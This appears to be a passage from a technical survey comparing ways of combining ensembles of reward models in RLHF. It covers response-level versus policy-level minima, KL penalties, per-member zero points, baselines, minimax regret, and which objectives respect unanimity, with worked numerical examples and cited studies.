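Mertens and colleagues recommend choosing between SER and ESR according to when the benefit or harm occurs. SER suits a company that processes large numbers of videos each day and cares about averages, while ESR suits a patient who will undergo a treatment once and cares about that one outcome. They also argue that one problem can require several timescales together. For example, a worker exposed to a toxic substance can be harmed by a single large dose, by a month's total or by years of low exposure.

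Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, offer two of these minima. Their robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. It infers a set of reward functions that the designer might have meant, and plans for the worst of them. For a trajectory ξ that passes through states s_t, the robot maximises one of these:

min_i R_i(ξ) (trajectory-wide), or Σ_t min_i R_i(s_t) (per time step).

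Taking the minimum at each state is more conservative than taking it over the whole trajectory, because a different reward function can supply the minimum at each step. The per-state minimum is also an ordinary reward function on states, so standard planning methods can handle it, whereas the trajectory-wide minimum may not break down into a reward for each state.

Both formulas rank single trajectories. In a deterministic world, a fixed plan leads to one trajectory, so its trajectory-wide minimum is also the plan's policy-level minimum. If chance affects the outcome, averaging the trajectory-wide minimum over trajectories gives ESR.

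In experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot trained on grass and dirt later encountered lava. In an initial comparison of planning methods, taking the minimum at each time step was substantially more robust than taking it over the whole trajectory. They suspect this is because their inference method represents the possible rewards by a limited sample. With a per-step minimum, different sampled functions can capture the worst case for different types of terrain, but with a trajectory-wide minimum, one function has to capture it for every type at once. Their results also depended on where they set each reward function's zero point.

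### What the KL penalty changes

Developers usually subtract the KL penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), from either minimum. With β and π_ref fixed, the penalty depends only on the policy, so each policy still has a single score and the preferences remain complete. If a policy gives responses that π_ref never gives, its penalty is infinite, and all such policies tie for last place.

The KL penalty breaks independence even with a single reward model. Suppose π_ref gives X and Y half the time each, and the reward model scores them equally. Always giving X and always giving Y then tie, because they have the same reward and the same penalty. If we mix each policy half and half with always giving Y, the first becomes π_ref and has no penalty, while the second still always gives Y and has the same penalty as before, so they no longer tie. When the response-level objective includes a KL penalty, only its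 reward term satisfies independence.

Worst-case optimisation, as Coste and colleagues define it, is response-level. In reinforcement learning, they subtract β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] from each response's minimum, which averages to the KL penalty. The best policy for this objective is the standard solution with R_min as the reward:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(R_min(x, y)/β).

The policy-level objective has no single reward function to put into this formula, but a minimax argument supplies one. Let w be a list of nonnegative weights that sum to 1, one for each member, and define

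J(π, w) = Σ_i w_i E_π[ R_i(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

1. For a fixed policy, the lowest value of J over all weightings puts all the weight on the member with the lowest average. The policy-level objective is therefore max_π min_w J(π, w).
2. J is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, because the average rewards are linear in the policy and the KL divergence is convex. With finitely many responses, Sion's minimax theorem then allows us to swap the order, so max_π min_w J = min_w max_π J.
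3. Let π* be a policy that achieves the maximum on the left, w* a weighting that achieves the minimum on the right, and v the common value. Then J(π*, w*) is at least v, because v is the lowest value that any weighting gives π*. It is also at most v, because v is the highest value that any policy achieves under w*. So π* is a best policy for the fixed weights w*.

With β above zero, each weighting has only one best policy, so

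π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(Σ_i w*_i R_i(x, y)/β).

In the example, suppose π_ref produces X, Y and Z equally often. By symmetry, w* puts half the weight on each member, so the weighted averages are 1 for X, 1 for Y and 0.5 for Z. The response-level rewards are 0, 0 and 0.5. The next table shows how often each optimised policy produces each response.

| Response | Response-level, β = 1 | Policy-level, β = 1 | Response-level, β = 0.1 | Policy-level, β = 0.1 |
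|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 27.4% | 38.4% | 0.7% | 49.8% |
| Y | 27.4% | 38.4% | 0.7% | 49.8% |
| Z | 45.2% | 23.3% | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the minimax argument to avoid reinforcement learning on the combined objective. They adjust the members' rewards to a shared scale and start with a separate policy optimised for each member. They prove that the policy that is best under the policy-level minimum is proportional to a weighted product of the members' policies, Π_i π_i(y | x)^(w*_i), so they only need to find the weights.

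The response-level optimum combines the same policies differently. It multiplies each member's probabilities by a constant for the prompt, then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest result. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* uses a formula of this kind. It samples a response from one member's policy, then accepts or rejects it by comparing its probability under that policy with the lowest probability any member gives it. This takes longer when the members don't put much probability on the same responses.

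### Why the policy-level rule isn't a fixed average

Despite the minimax result, a policy-level minimum is not equivalent to a weighted average. The optimisation determines the weights w*, which depend on the available responses, π_ref and β. Averaging with these weights also need not reproduce the rest of the ranking. With half the weight on each member, always giving X averages 1 and beats always giving Z, but the policy-level rule ranks Z above X.

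Removing Y from the available responses changes the weights. The first member's average is now never above the second's for any mixture of X and Z, so w* puts all its weight on the first member. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the best policy gives X about 148 times as often as Z when Y is available, but Z about 148 times as often as X when Y is removed. Under the response-level rule, the ratio of X to Z is the same with or without Y, because R_min doesn't change.

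Without a KL penalty, a suitable weighted average still exists, but other policies may score as high on it as the chosen policy. For example, equal weights give every mixture of X and Y an average of 1, but only the even mixture has a policy-level minimum of 1.

### Policy-level methods in practice

The best-known policy-level method applies the minimum to groups of people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a reward model r_u for each group u and choose the policy that maximises

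min_u E_π[ r_u(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

They take the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which aims to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. If they don't know the groups in advance, they assign each person to the reward model that best explains that person's choices, refit the models, and repeat. During training, they repeatedly find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and update the policy to raise that group's reward.

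In one experiment, 80% of the simulated raters preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy produced positive, short ones. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with those of the starting model. The max-min policy won 57.8% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 55.6% by the second's. A policy trained on one reward model, using data in which the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, won 56.0% and 45.0%. The comparison used only 50 prompts, so these percentages are rough.

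A policy-level minimum over groups protects each group's average. If X pleases only the second group and Y pleases only the first, a coin flip between them gives both groups an average of 1, but every response leaves one group with 0. Saito draws the same distinction for fairness in *Preference for randomization*: a lottery over outcomes can make people equal beforehand without making them equal afterwards. A developer who wants every response to be acceptable to every group needs a response-level rule.

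Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, keep the max-min objective but change how they estimate the rewards. They put the KL penalty inside the minimum, which makes no difference because it is the same for every group. Separate reward models work poorly for a small group with little data, so they learn features shared by all the groups from the whole dataset and fit only the weights on those features separately. Their algorithm maximises

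min_u { E_π[ r_u(x, y) ] − η · Γ(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) },

where η is a positive number and Γ(π) measures how poorly the data cover the policy's average output. When the minority made up 1% of the raters in a film-review task, its average score was 0.687, compared with 0.590 for MaxMin-RLHF. On mathematics problems, the new method did better for minorities of up to 10%, but worse at 15% and 20%.

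The policy-level minimum can also guard against errors in a single reward. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) take the lowest average reward over a continuous range of reward models that are plausible given the data. These models differ only in their last layer, so they don't need separate training. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is less conservative than penalising each response for its own uncertainty. In the basic version, this is because uncertainties in opposite directions can cancel when averaged over the policy's responses, as they do for X and Y.

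They also compared their method with one that used the same uncertainty estimates but applied a penalty to each response. On a summarisation task, evaluators preferred the policy-level method's summaries 67% of the time and the per-response method's 30%. But the policy-level method also compared its output with a set of reference responses, and removing these made it much worse on this task, so we can't attribute the whole gap to where the minimum was taken.

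In code, a response-level objective takes the minimum across members for each sampled response, while a policy-level one averages each member's scores over a batch and then takes the minimum. Because a batch is only a sample of what the policy produces, a policy-level objective can behave more like a response-level one when batches are small. With one response per batch, the two calculations are identical. For the coin flip between X and Y, the policy-level calculation gives 0.5 on average with two responses per batch and about 0.92 with 100, compared with the true value of 1.

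## How each reward model's zero point changes the ranking

The worst-case rule compares scores across members, so its ranking depends on each member's zero point. A third test for an ensemble objective is to add the same constant to all of one member's scores and see whether the ranking changes.

Here are A and B again, before and after adding 3 to the first member's scores.

| Option | Original scores | Lowest | New scores | Lowest |
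|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | 1 | (4, 3) | 3 |
| B | (3, 2) | 2 | (6, 2) | 2 |

The worst-case choice flips from B to A. The first member still scores B 2 points above A, and the second still scores A 1 point above B. The unanimity rule uses only these differences, so A and B are incomparable both before and after the change.

The worst-case ranking flips once the constant exceeds 1. When the constant is 2 or more, the second member gives each option its lowest score, so the worst-case ranking is the same as the second member's. For any finite set of options, lowering one member's scores by a large enough constant makes the worst-case ranking identical to that member's.

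The worst-case rule therefore ranks f at least as high as g for every choice of constants exactly when every member scores f at least as high as g. If some member scored f lower, we could lower all of that member's scores by a constant until they were the lowest for both f and g, and the rule would then rank f below g. If no member scores f lower, the constants don't matter, because the worst-case rule never contradicts a ranking on which all the members agree. So if the zero points are unknown, only the unanimity rule's rankings are sure to hold. The worst-case rule ranks the remaining pairs by assuming a common scale.

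Ranking by a fixed average requires the members' scores to share a unit but not a zero point. Adding a constant to one member's scores shifts every option's average by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, but changing a member's unit can reverse it. With equal weights, A averages 2 and B averages 2.5. If we triple the second member's scores, A averages 5 and B averages 4.5.

| Change to the scores | Unanimity rule | Fixed weighted average | Worst-case rule |
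|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same constant to every member | Same ranking | Same ranking | Same ranking |
| Add a constant to one member | Same ranking | Same ranking | Can change |
| Multiply one member by a positive number | Same ranking | Can change | Can change |

An objective that fails the third test can't be the unanimity rule. Passing it doesn't show that preferences are incomplete, since the fixed average also passes.

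### Why training leaves the zero point open

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, a reward model r(x, y) therefore fits the comparisons exactly as well as r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt.

With a single reward model, adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x is harmless. Best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt, so their ranking doesn't change. The best policy under a KL penalty doesn't change either, because the factor e^(C(x)/β) multiplies every response's weight and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. In an ensemble, each member has its own C_i(x), and training can leave the first member 3 points higher than the others on one prompt and 3 points lower on the next. Eisenstein and colleagues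 therefore call order statistics such as the minimum and the median "meaningless" unless some constraint relates the members' constants to each other.

Their solution is to add a penalty when training each reward model. Written as a loss to minimise, with y⁺ for the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ for the other one, it is

−E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ] + η · E[ ( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )² ],

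where η is a small positive number. Adding C to both rewards leaves the first term unchanged and adds 2C to the sum in the second. The penalty is therefore smallest when the two rewards are equally far above and below zero. If a prompt has several pairs, the best constant centres their average midpoint at zero.

Suppose A and B are the only training pair for a prompt. The first member's midpoint is 2 and the second's is 2.5, so after centring A scores (−1, 0.5) and B scores (1, −0.5). B has the higher minimum, and adding a constant to either member's original scores would not change this. If the raters had instead compared A with C, which scores (2, 5) before centring, the midpoints would be 1.5 and 4. A would then score (−0.5, −1) and B would score (1.5, −2), so A would have the higher minimum. The penalty fixes each member's zero point, but the ranking of A and B now depends on which responses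 the raters compared. For a prompt outside the training data, the zero point also depends on how the network generalises.

Some reward models learn from labels on individual responses, such as whether a summary is factually accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues note that these models have no free constant and can be combined without adjustment. The labels fix each model's zero point, but if one member scores factuality and another scores toxicity, someone still has to decide which factuality score is as bad as a given toxicity score.

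### Calibration after training

A developer can also adjust the scores after training. Afrin and Shihab, who study ensembles of reward models and language-model judges, convert each member's raw score s_j to

r_j(x, y) = ( s_j(x, y) − μ_j ) / τ_j.

Here μ_j is the member's centre and τ_j is its scale. The calibration data are separate from the data used for training, searching over responses and final evaluation. They warn that replacing scores with ranks would not justify adding the ranks up. If equal steps in a raw score don't represent equal steps in quality, the conversion has to be learned against a common target.

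This calibration uses one μ_j for all prompts, so it doesn't remove constants that vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose the first member scores 3 points too high on half the prompts and 3 points too low on the other half. Its errors average zero, so subtracting an overall mean doesn't remove them. If A and B are the candidate responses to every prompt, the worst-case rule picks A on the first half and B on the second, although each member's score difference between A and B is the same on every prompt.

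Afrin and Shihab mostly analyse the average, for which these offsets change a response's absolute score but not which response to a prompt scores highest. However, the offsets inflate their measure of disagreement between members. If two members agree about every difference in quality but one scores everything 3 points higher, the measure counts them as disagreeing. Zero points are therefore also a problem for an objective that penalises disagreement.

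*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* corrects the zero point separately for each prompt. Before taking the minimum, it subtracts from each member's reward that member's average over responses to the same prompt, using data the member was not trained on. This is justified because comparisons can't reveal the true reward's level, so the true reward can be assumed to average zero over the responses in the data. The correction needs other responses to the same prompt, so a developer would have to generate some for a new prompt.

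### Scoring against a baseline

Instead of looking for a neutral zero, a developer can pick one option b as the baseline and score every other option by its worst-case improvement over b:

V_b(f) = min_i [ R_i(f) − R_i(b) ].

Any constant added to a member's scores cancels out, so the ranking passes the third test. If at least one member is right about how f compares with b, then f is better than b by at least V_b(f).

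The baseline b has value 0, and V_b(f) is zero or more exactly when every member scores f at least as high as b, so the sign of V_b shows whether f passes the unanimity test against b. An agent that maximises V_b therefore leaves the baseline only for an option that no member scores lower than b. It strictly prefers the new option only if every member scores it strictly higher, because a single member that scores the two equally brings the minimum down to 0, a tie with b.

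With A and B, whichever option is the baseline wins.

| Baseline | Differences for the other option | V_b of the other option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B: (2, −1) | −1 | A |
| B | A: (−2, 1) | −2 | B |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this in the planning appendix of *Inverse Reward Design*. Their reward functions are weighted sums of features of the robot's path, such as how much grass it crosses. Adding a constant to each feature doesn't affect a robot that maximises expected reward, but it can change what a worst-case planner does. In their example, a robot chooses between two actions, and the designer shifts the features so that they are all zero for the second action. The robot then takes the second action unless every plausible reward function prefers the first. They call this behaviour clearly undesirable, because the zero of a feature encoding is usually arbitrary,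 and conclude that "rewards are not absolute, they are relative".

They tried three reference points.

- The initial state. Every reward function gives the starting position a value of zero, so the robot tries to stay where it is when it is very uncertain about the rewards.
- The training environment. The zero is the average of the features the robot would have met there while optimising its designer's reward function, so the robot falls back on reproducing its training behaviour.
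- All possible trajectories. From each reward function's score, they subtract the logarithm of the sum of e^(reward) over every trajectory, which roughly controls for how much reward is available.

In an initial comparison, the training environment worked best. They think this is because their test maps were similar to their training maps, so the robot could usually find a path like those it had seen. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

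Other researchers include the baseline deliberately. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) subtracts the value of a reference policy because its data can be used to measure uncertainty about the difference between two trajectories' rewards, but not about a single trajectory's reward. This is compatible with the objection in *Inverse Reward Design*, which is about a zero that nobody chose. When b is the default, such as continuing to use the current model, a developer may well want to require strong evidence before departing from it.

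### The reference policy as baseline

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use the reference policy as the baseline in RLHF. Given a set of plausible reward models, they look for the policy that maximises

min_i { E_π[ R_i(x, y) ] − E_π_ref[ R_i(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

This objective scores a policy by the smallest average improvement over π_ref that it achieves under any reward model in the ensemble. Measuring improvement cancels constant differences between the reward models, and any other policy could replace π_ref as the baseline.

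If the set of reward models is too small, it may contain no good approximation of the true reward. If it is too large, almost any change will score badly under some model in it, and the best policy will be nearly identical to π_ref. Even a little disagreement can cause this, as the example with A and B shows. If these are the only two responses, then whatever proportion π_ref gives them in, producing B more often lowers the second member's average reward, and producing A more often lowers the first's. Every change has a negative worst case, so the best policy is π_ref, even without the KL penalty.

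Each reward model in the set has its own best policy under the KL penalty. Fisch and colleagues also show that the worst-case optimum is whichever of these policies is closest to π_ref, measured by KL(π_ref ‖ π). For this to hold in general, the set must include weighted averages of the reward models. If π_ref gives A and B equally often, neither member's own best policy is π_ref. But an average with weight 1/3 on the first member and 2/3 on the second scores the two responses equally, so its best policy is π_ref.

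For their summarisation experiments, they trained an "oracle" reward model and used its preferences to relabel every pair of summaries. From the relabelled data they drew five subsets, in which the oracle preferred the longer summary in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of pairs. They trained one reward model on each subset so the models would differ in how much they rewarded length. Making a summary longer without otherwise changing it should then do little to raise its worst-case score. They trained the policies on an approximation of the objective above. When the preference data were biased with respect to length, the paper's methods did better than standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On unbiased data the results were similar.

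The order of averaging and taking the minimum matters here as well. Suppose π_ref gives A and B half the time each, so the two members' average scores for it are 2 and 2.5. If we subtract these averages from the members' scores and then take the minimum for each response, A gets −1 and B gets −0.5. The reference policy then gets −0.75, which is lower than the −0.5 for always giving B. A response-level objective would therefore move from π_ref to always giving B, even though the second member scores that policy lower than π_ref. Subtracting the averages removes the members' free constants, but when the baseline randomises, only the policy-level objective, which averages before taking the minimum, keeps the agent at the baseline until every member scores a change at least as high.

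### Inertia at one fixed point

An agent that keeps A when A is the baseline, and B when B is the baseline, behaves rather like an agent with incomplete preferences. But for any fixed baseline b, its preferences are complete, because V_b gives each option a single score. For example, let the baseline be N, which both members score at 0. V_N is then the ordinary minimum of the members' scores, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. Every member scores both options above N, so the agent will leave N for either. V_N also ranks B above A, even though the members disagree about that pair.

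The two rules also differ when the agent isn't at the baseline. Suppose B is the baseline but the agent currently holds A. If offered B, a worst-case agent switches, because B is worth 0 and A is worth −2. An agent that required unanimous agreement before giving up its current option would keep A.

Bewley's inertia assumption describes the second agent. In the first of his three versions, the assumption applies to options that arrive by surprise, and any option the agent accepts becomes the new status quo. If we replace his probability distributions with ensemble members, an agent that starts at N and is offered A first takes it and then refuses B. If B comes first, it takes B and refuses A. An agent that maximises V_N ends up with B in either order.

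| Order of offers, starting at N | Fixed baseline N | Baseline moves to the current option |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Ends with B | Ends with A |
| B, then A | Ends with B | Ends with B |

Bewley's inertia is a tendency to stay put that is added to an incomplete ranking. A fixed baseline b builds that tendency into a complete ranking, but only at b. Arguments that inertia makes an agent safer may need it to hold wherever the agent happens to be, so it is worth checking whether b moves. Some training methods move b by updating the reference policy as they go. Each round then has its own complete ranking, but no single ranking covers all the rounds.

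### Minimax regret: a baseline that moves with the menu

Another approach is to compare each option with the best that was available. A member's regret for an option is the difference between its highest score for anything on the menu, M, and its score for that option. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret across the members is smallest:

min_f max_i [ max_{g ∈ M} R_i(g) − R_i(f) ].

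This rule uses the baseline formula, but each member's baseline is the option on the menu that the member scores highest. A constant added to all of a member's scores again cancels, so the rule passes the third test. The logarithmic reference point that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried works similarly, because it uses a sum of exponentials, which depends mostly on its largest terms.

The baselines change when the menu does. Suppose a new option G, which scores (0, 6), joins A and B.

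| Option | Scores | Largest regret, menu {A, B} | Largest regret, menu {A, B, G} |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| B | (3, 2) | 1 | 4 |
| G | (0, 6) | not available | 3 |

When A and B are the only options, B has the smaller maximum regret. Adding G raises the second member's highest score from 3 to 6, which increases B's maximum regret to 4 and A's to 3, so A ranks above B and ties with G for first. If G scored (−1, 6) instead, its maximum regret would be 4 and A would rank first alone. Adding G would then change the agent's choice from B to A, even though the agent doesn't choose G.

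For any menu, each option has one number and the preferences are complete. But the ranking of A and B is undefined without the rest of the menu. This could affect best-of-n selection, where the menu is the n responses the policy samples. Two responses could swap places because of a third that neither the user nor the developer looks at.

If the agent can randomise, the best policy for A and B gives A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, and its largest regret is 2/3. When G, at (0, 6), becomes available, the best policy gives B with probability 3/7 and G with probability 4/7. It never gives A, even though always giving A has a smaller largest regret than always giving B. A ranking of individual responses therefore doesn't show which of them the best policy will use.

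### Regret as a training objective

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to a single learned reward model and the range of errors it might contain. Their objective is

min_π max_{P ∈ U_δ} [ max_π′ J_P(π′) − J_P(π) ].

P is a probability distribution over reward functions, and J_P(π) is the average reward of policy π when the reward function is drawn from P. The set U_δ contains every P within Wasserstein distance δ of the learned reward model on every prompt. Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. The inner maximum is the average reward of the best policy for P.

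When the policy can treat each prompt separately, the problem splits into one problem per prompt. In the version behind Wang and colleagues' algorithm, the true rewards can be any list of numbers whose absolute differences from the learned rewards r̂ add up to at most δ. For a policy that gives response k with probability π_k, the largest possible regret is

δ + max_k ( r̂_k − δπ_k ) − Σ_k π_k r̂_k.

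In the worst case, the entire error falls on one response that has a high learned reward and that the policy rarely gives. The learned model underrates this response by δ.

Suppose two responses have learned rewards of 1 and 0. If δ is at most 1, the least-regret policy always gives the first. At δ = 2 it gives the first 75% of the time, and as δ grows it approaches an even split. If we instead maximise the worst-case average reward over the same set of errors, the best policy is an even split for every δ above 1, as though the learned rewards were equal. Wang and colleagues say regret is less pessimistic because it still uses the learned model's ranking to set the hedge.

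The experiments compared the methods by the highest score each reached on a separate "gold" reward, which stands in for true quality. The regret method reached 1.43. GRPO and PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that optimise the learned reward directly, reached 1.27 and 1.20, and worst-case reward reached only 0.79. The regret and worst-case methods both accounted for errors around a single reward model, so we can't infer from these scores how regret would compare with a minimum over several separately trained ensemble members.

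## Which common ensemble objectives are complete and which are not

This table classifies common ways of using an ensemble of k members. For each option, μ, σ² and σ are the mean, variance and standard deviation of its k scores. An objective respects unanimity if it ranks f above g whenever every member scores f strictly higher. It depends on the menu if adding or removing other options can change how it ranks f and g.

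| Objective | Formula | Complete | Respects unanimity | Needs a common scale | Depends on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ(f) | Yes | Yes | Unit only | No |
| Median | Middle score of f | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimum | min_i R_i(f) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lower quantile or CVaR | m-th lowest score, or average of the m lowest | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean minus variance | μ(f) − λσ²(f) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
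| Mean minus standard deviation | μ(f) − λσ(f) | Yes | Only if λ ≤ 1/√(k − 1) | Yes | No |
| Entropic score | −β log[ (1/k) Σ_i e^(−R_i(f)/β) ] | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weight averaging | Score from one network with the members' average parameters | Yes | Not guaranteed | Unit only | No |
| Nominal plus worst case | λ E_π[R̂] + (1 − λ) min_i E_π[R_i] | Yes | Depends on R̂ | Yes | No |
| Pareto dominance | R_i(f) ≥ R_i(g) for every i | No | Yes | No | No |
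| Interval dominance | min_i R_i(f) ≥ max_i R_i(g) | No | Leaves some agreed pairs unranked | Yes | No |
| Training on agreed pairs | Keep a pair only if no two members disagree about it | Data: no. Trained model: yes | Not guaranteed | No | No |
| Abstaining on disagreement | Score f only if max_i R_i(f) − min_i R_i(f) ≤ τ | Not without a fallback | Depends on the fallback | Yes | Depends on the fallback |

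### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Hahami and colleagues derive three of the complete rules from a single formula. They treat the members' scores for a response as possible values of its true reward, each with probability 1/k. An imaginary adversary then replaces these equal probabilities, p, with another distribution, Q, to make the average reward low. Moving away from p has a cost, measured by the KL divergence. The response's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

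min_Q { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log[ (1/k) Σ_i e^(−R_i/β) ].

The adversary's best Q gives member i a probability proportional to e^(−R_i/β), so the lowest scorers count most. If β is very large, Q stays close to equal probabilities and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the lowest scorer and the effective reward becomes the minimum. Between these limits, we can expand the formula in powers of 1/β:

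μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here κ₃ measures how lopsided the scores are. Dropping everything after the second term leaves the mean minus a variance penalty, with λ = 1/(2β). This is exact if the possible rewards are normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, but they note that the two play different roles and needn't be equal.

All three rules score each option with a single number, so they are complete. Lowering β makes the objective more pessimistic, but it ends at the worst-case rule, and no value of β gives the unanimity rule.

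The entropic score is never more than β log k above the minimum. In the five-member example, four members score one response at 10 and the fifth scores it at 2, while all five score another response at 2.1. The minimum favours the second response. The entropic score of the first is about 2 + β log 5 when β is small, so it exceeds the second's score once β is above about 0.06. At β = 1 the first response scores 3.6, still far below its average of 8.4.

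### A complete ranking can contradict every member

The entropic score goes up whenever any member's score goes up, so it respects unanimity. The variance penalty can violate unanimity. With λ = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1, it ranks (0, 0) above (1, 9), although both members prefer (1, 9).

| Scores | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Entropic score, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
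| (1, 9) | 5 | 16 | −3 | 1.69 |

With two members and this λ, raising the higher score lowers the result once the scores are more than 2 apart. The ranking also depends on the unit of the scores, even if every member uses the same one. Dividing all the scores by 10 turns (1, 9) into (0.1, 0.9), which gets 0.42 and now ranks above (0, 0).

In best-of-n experiments, Coste and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best, though many other values also did well. Neither the variance penalty nor the minimum led to overoptimisation in these experiments, but the plain average did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. So an objective that can contradict all its members may still perform well, presumably because members trained on the same data seldom disagree enough for the contradiction to matter. Developers have less reason to expect this when the members score different goals.

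Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance can fail in the same way. With five members and λ = 1, the scores (1, 1, 1, 1, 11) have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, so the rule gives them −1 and ranks them below (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Here a small enough λ does solve the problem. With k members, no score can be more than √(k − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so the rule respects unanimity whenever λ is at most 1/√(k − 1), which is 0.5 for five members. With two members and λ = 1, the rule is identical to the minimum.

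Hahami and colleagues also point out that the variance penalty can push a response's score below the lowest score that any member gives it. This happens in the example with four scores of 10 and one of 2 if β = 0.5. The mean is 8.4 and the variance is 10.24, so the penalised score is −1.84, whereas the exact formula gives 2.8. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few members. With five members, Hahami and colleagues put the estimate's relative error at about 71%.

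Some developers save compute and storage by having ensemble members share a network, with a separate output layer, or head, for each member. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, take the minimum over three heads and report performance similar to three separate models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates the variance from ten heads, which take about 9 gigabytes of storage, compared with 90 for separate models. The classification in the table is the same for heads as for separate models.

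### Medians, quantiles and merged networks

If every member scores f above g, then f's lowest score is above g's lowest, its second-lowest is above g's second-lowest, and so on. The median and the other quantiles therefore respect unanimity, as does CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average of the lowest few scores. They differ in how much a dissenting member affects them. If four members give a score of 10 and one gives a 2, the median is 10 and the average of the two lowest scores is 6. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR when the possible rewards include rare extreme values, which make the entropic score hard to estimate.

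Taking the median score differs from having the members vote on each pair of options. For example, three members might give option A the scores (3, 1, 2), option B (2, 3, 1) and option C (1, 2, 3). Each option's median is 2, so the median rule ties all three. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. With an odd number of members and no tied scores, majority voting is complete and needs no common scale, but it isn't transitive.

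Weight averaging merges the members into one network by averaging their parameters. The merged network gives each response one number, so its preferences are complete. If the members share a network and differ only in linear heads, its score equals the average of their scores. Otherwise it can rank responses in the opposite order from every member. For example, suppose each member scores an input x as u · v · x. One member has u = 3 and v = 1, and the other has u = −1 and v = −3, so both give 3x. Averaging the parameters gives u = 1 and v = −1, so the merged network gives −x, which reverses the ranking. Members fine-tuned from the same starting network are unlikely to differ this much, but averaging itself doesn't prevent a reversal.

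### Mixing a nominal reward with the worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that a pure worst-case objective is too cautious and depends too heavily on which reward models are in the ensemble. They mix it with a nominal reward R̂, their best single estimate of the true reward. Leaving out the KL penalty, the objective is

λ E_π[ R̂(x, y) ] + (1 − λ) min_i E_π[ R_i(x, y) ].

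The objective is ordinary RLHF at λ = 1 and a policy-level minimum at λ = 0. For any λ in between, it still assigns each policy one number.

Their reward model has five heads, each of which outputs a mean and a standard deviation. For each response, they treat the head with the smallest standard deviation as the most confident and use its mean as the nominal reward. After 800 training steps, average benchmark accuracy was 2.42% higher at λ = 0.4 and 2.03% higher at λ = 0.6 than with ordinary RLHF. In a separate comparison, training on the lowest head score beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

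If the nominal reward always comes from the same head, the mixture respects unanimity. But choosing the most confident head separately for each response can violate unanimity. Suppose heads A and B give response x scores of 1 and 5, and response y scores of 2 and 6, so both score y higher. If B is more confident about x and A is more confident about y, the nominal rewards are 5 for x and 2 for y. At λ = 0.4, x gets 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 and y gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 2, so the mixture ranks x higher.

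### How often all the members agree

Researchers in multi-objective optimisation call the unanimity rule Pareto dominance and say that the better of two options dominates the other. The more often the members disagree, the more pairs of options the rule leaves unranked.

Suppose the k members rank a random pair independently and without ties, and each is equally likely to prefer either option. All k prefer the first with probability 2^(−k), and all k prefer the second with the same probability, so the unanimity rule ranks the pair with probability 2^(1−k). That is 50% for two members, 25% for three and about 6% for five.

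Real members are usually correlated, which raises these figures. Kendall's τ is a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, equal to 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Two members rank a share (1 + τ)/2 of pairs the same way. If three members all have the same τ with each other, all three agree on a share (1 + 3τ)/4 of pairs, so raising τ from 0 to 0.5 raises that share from 25% to 62.5%. A developer can measure τ directly, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does for ensembles of eight reward models by having each model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts.

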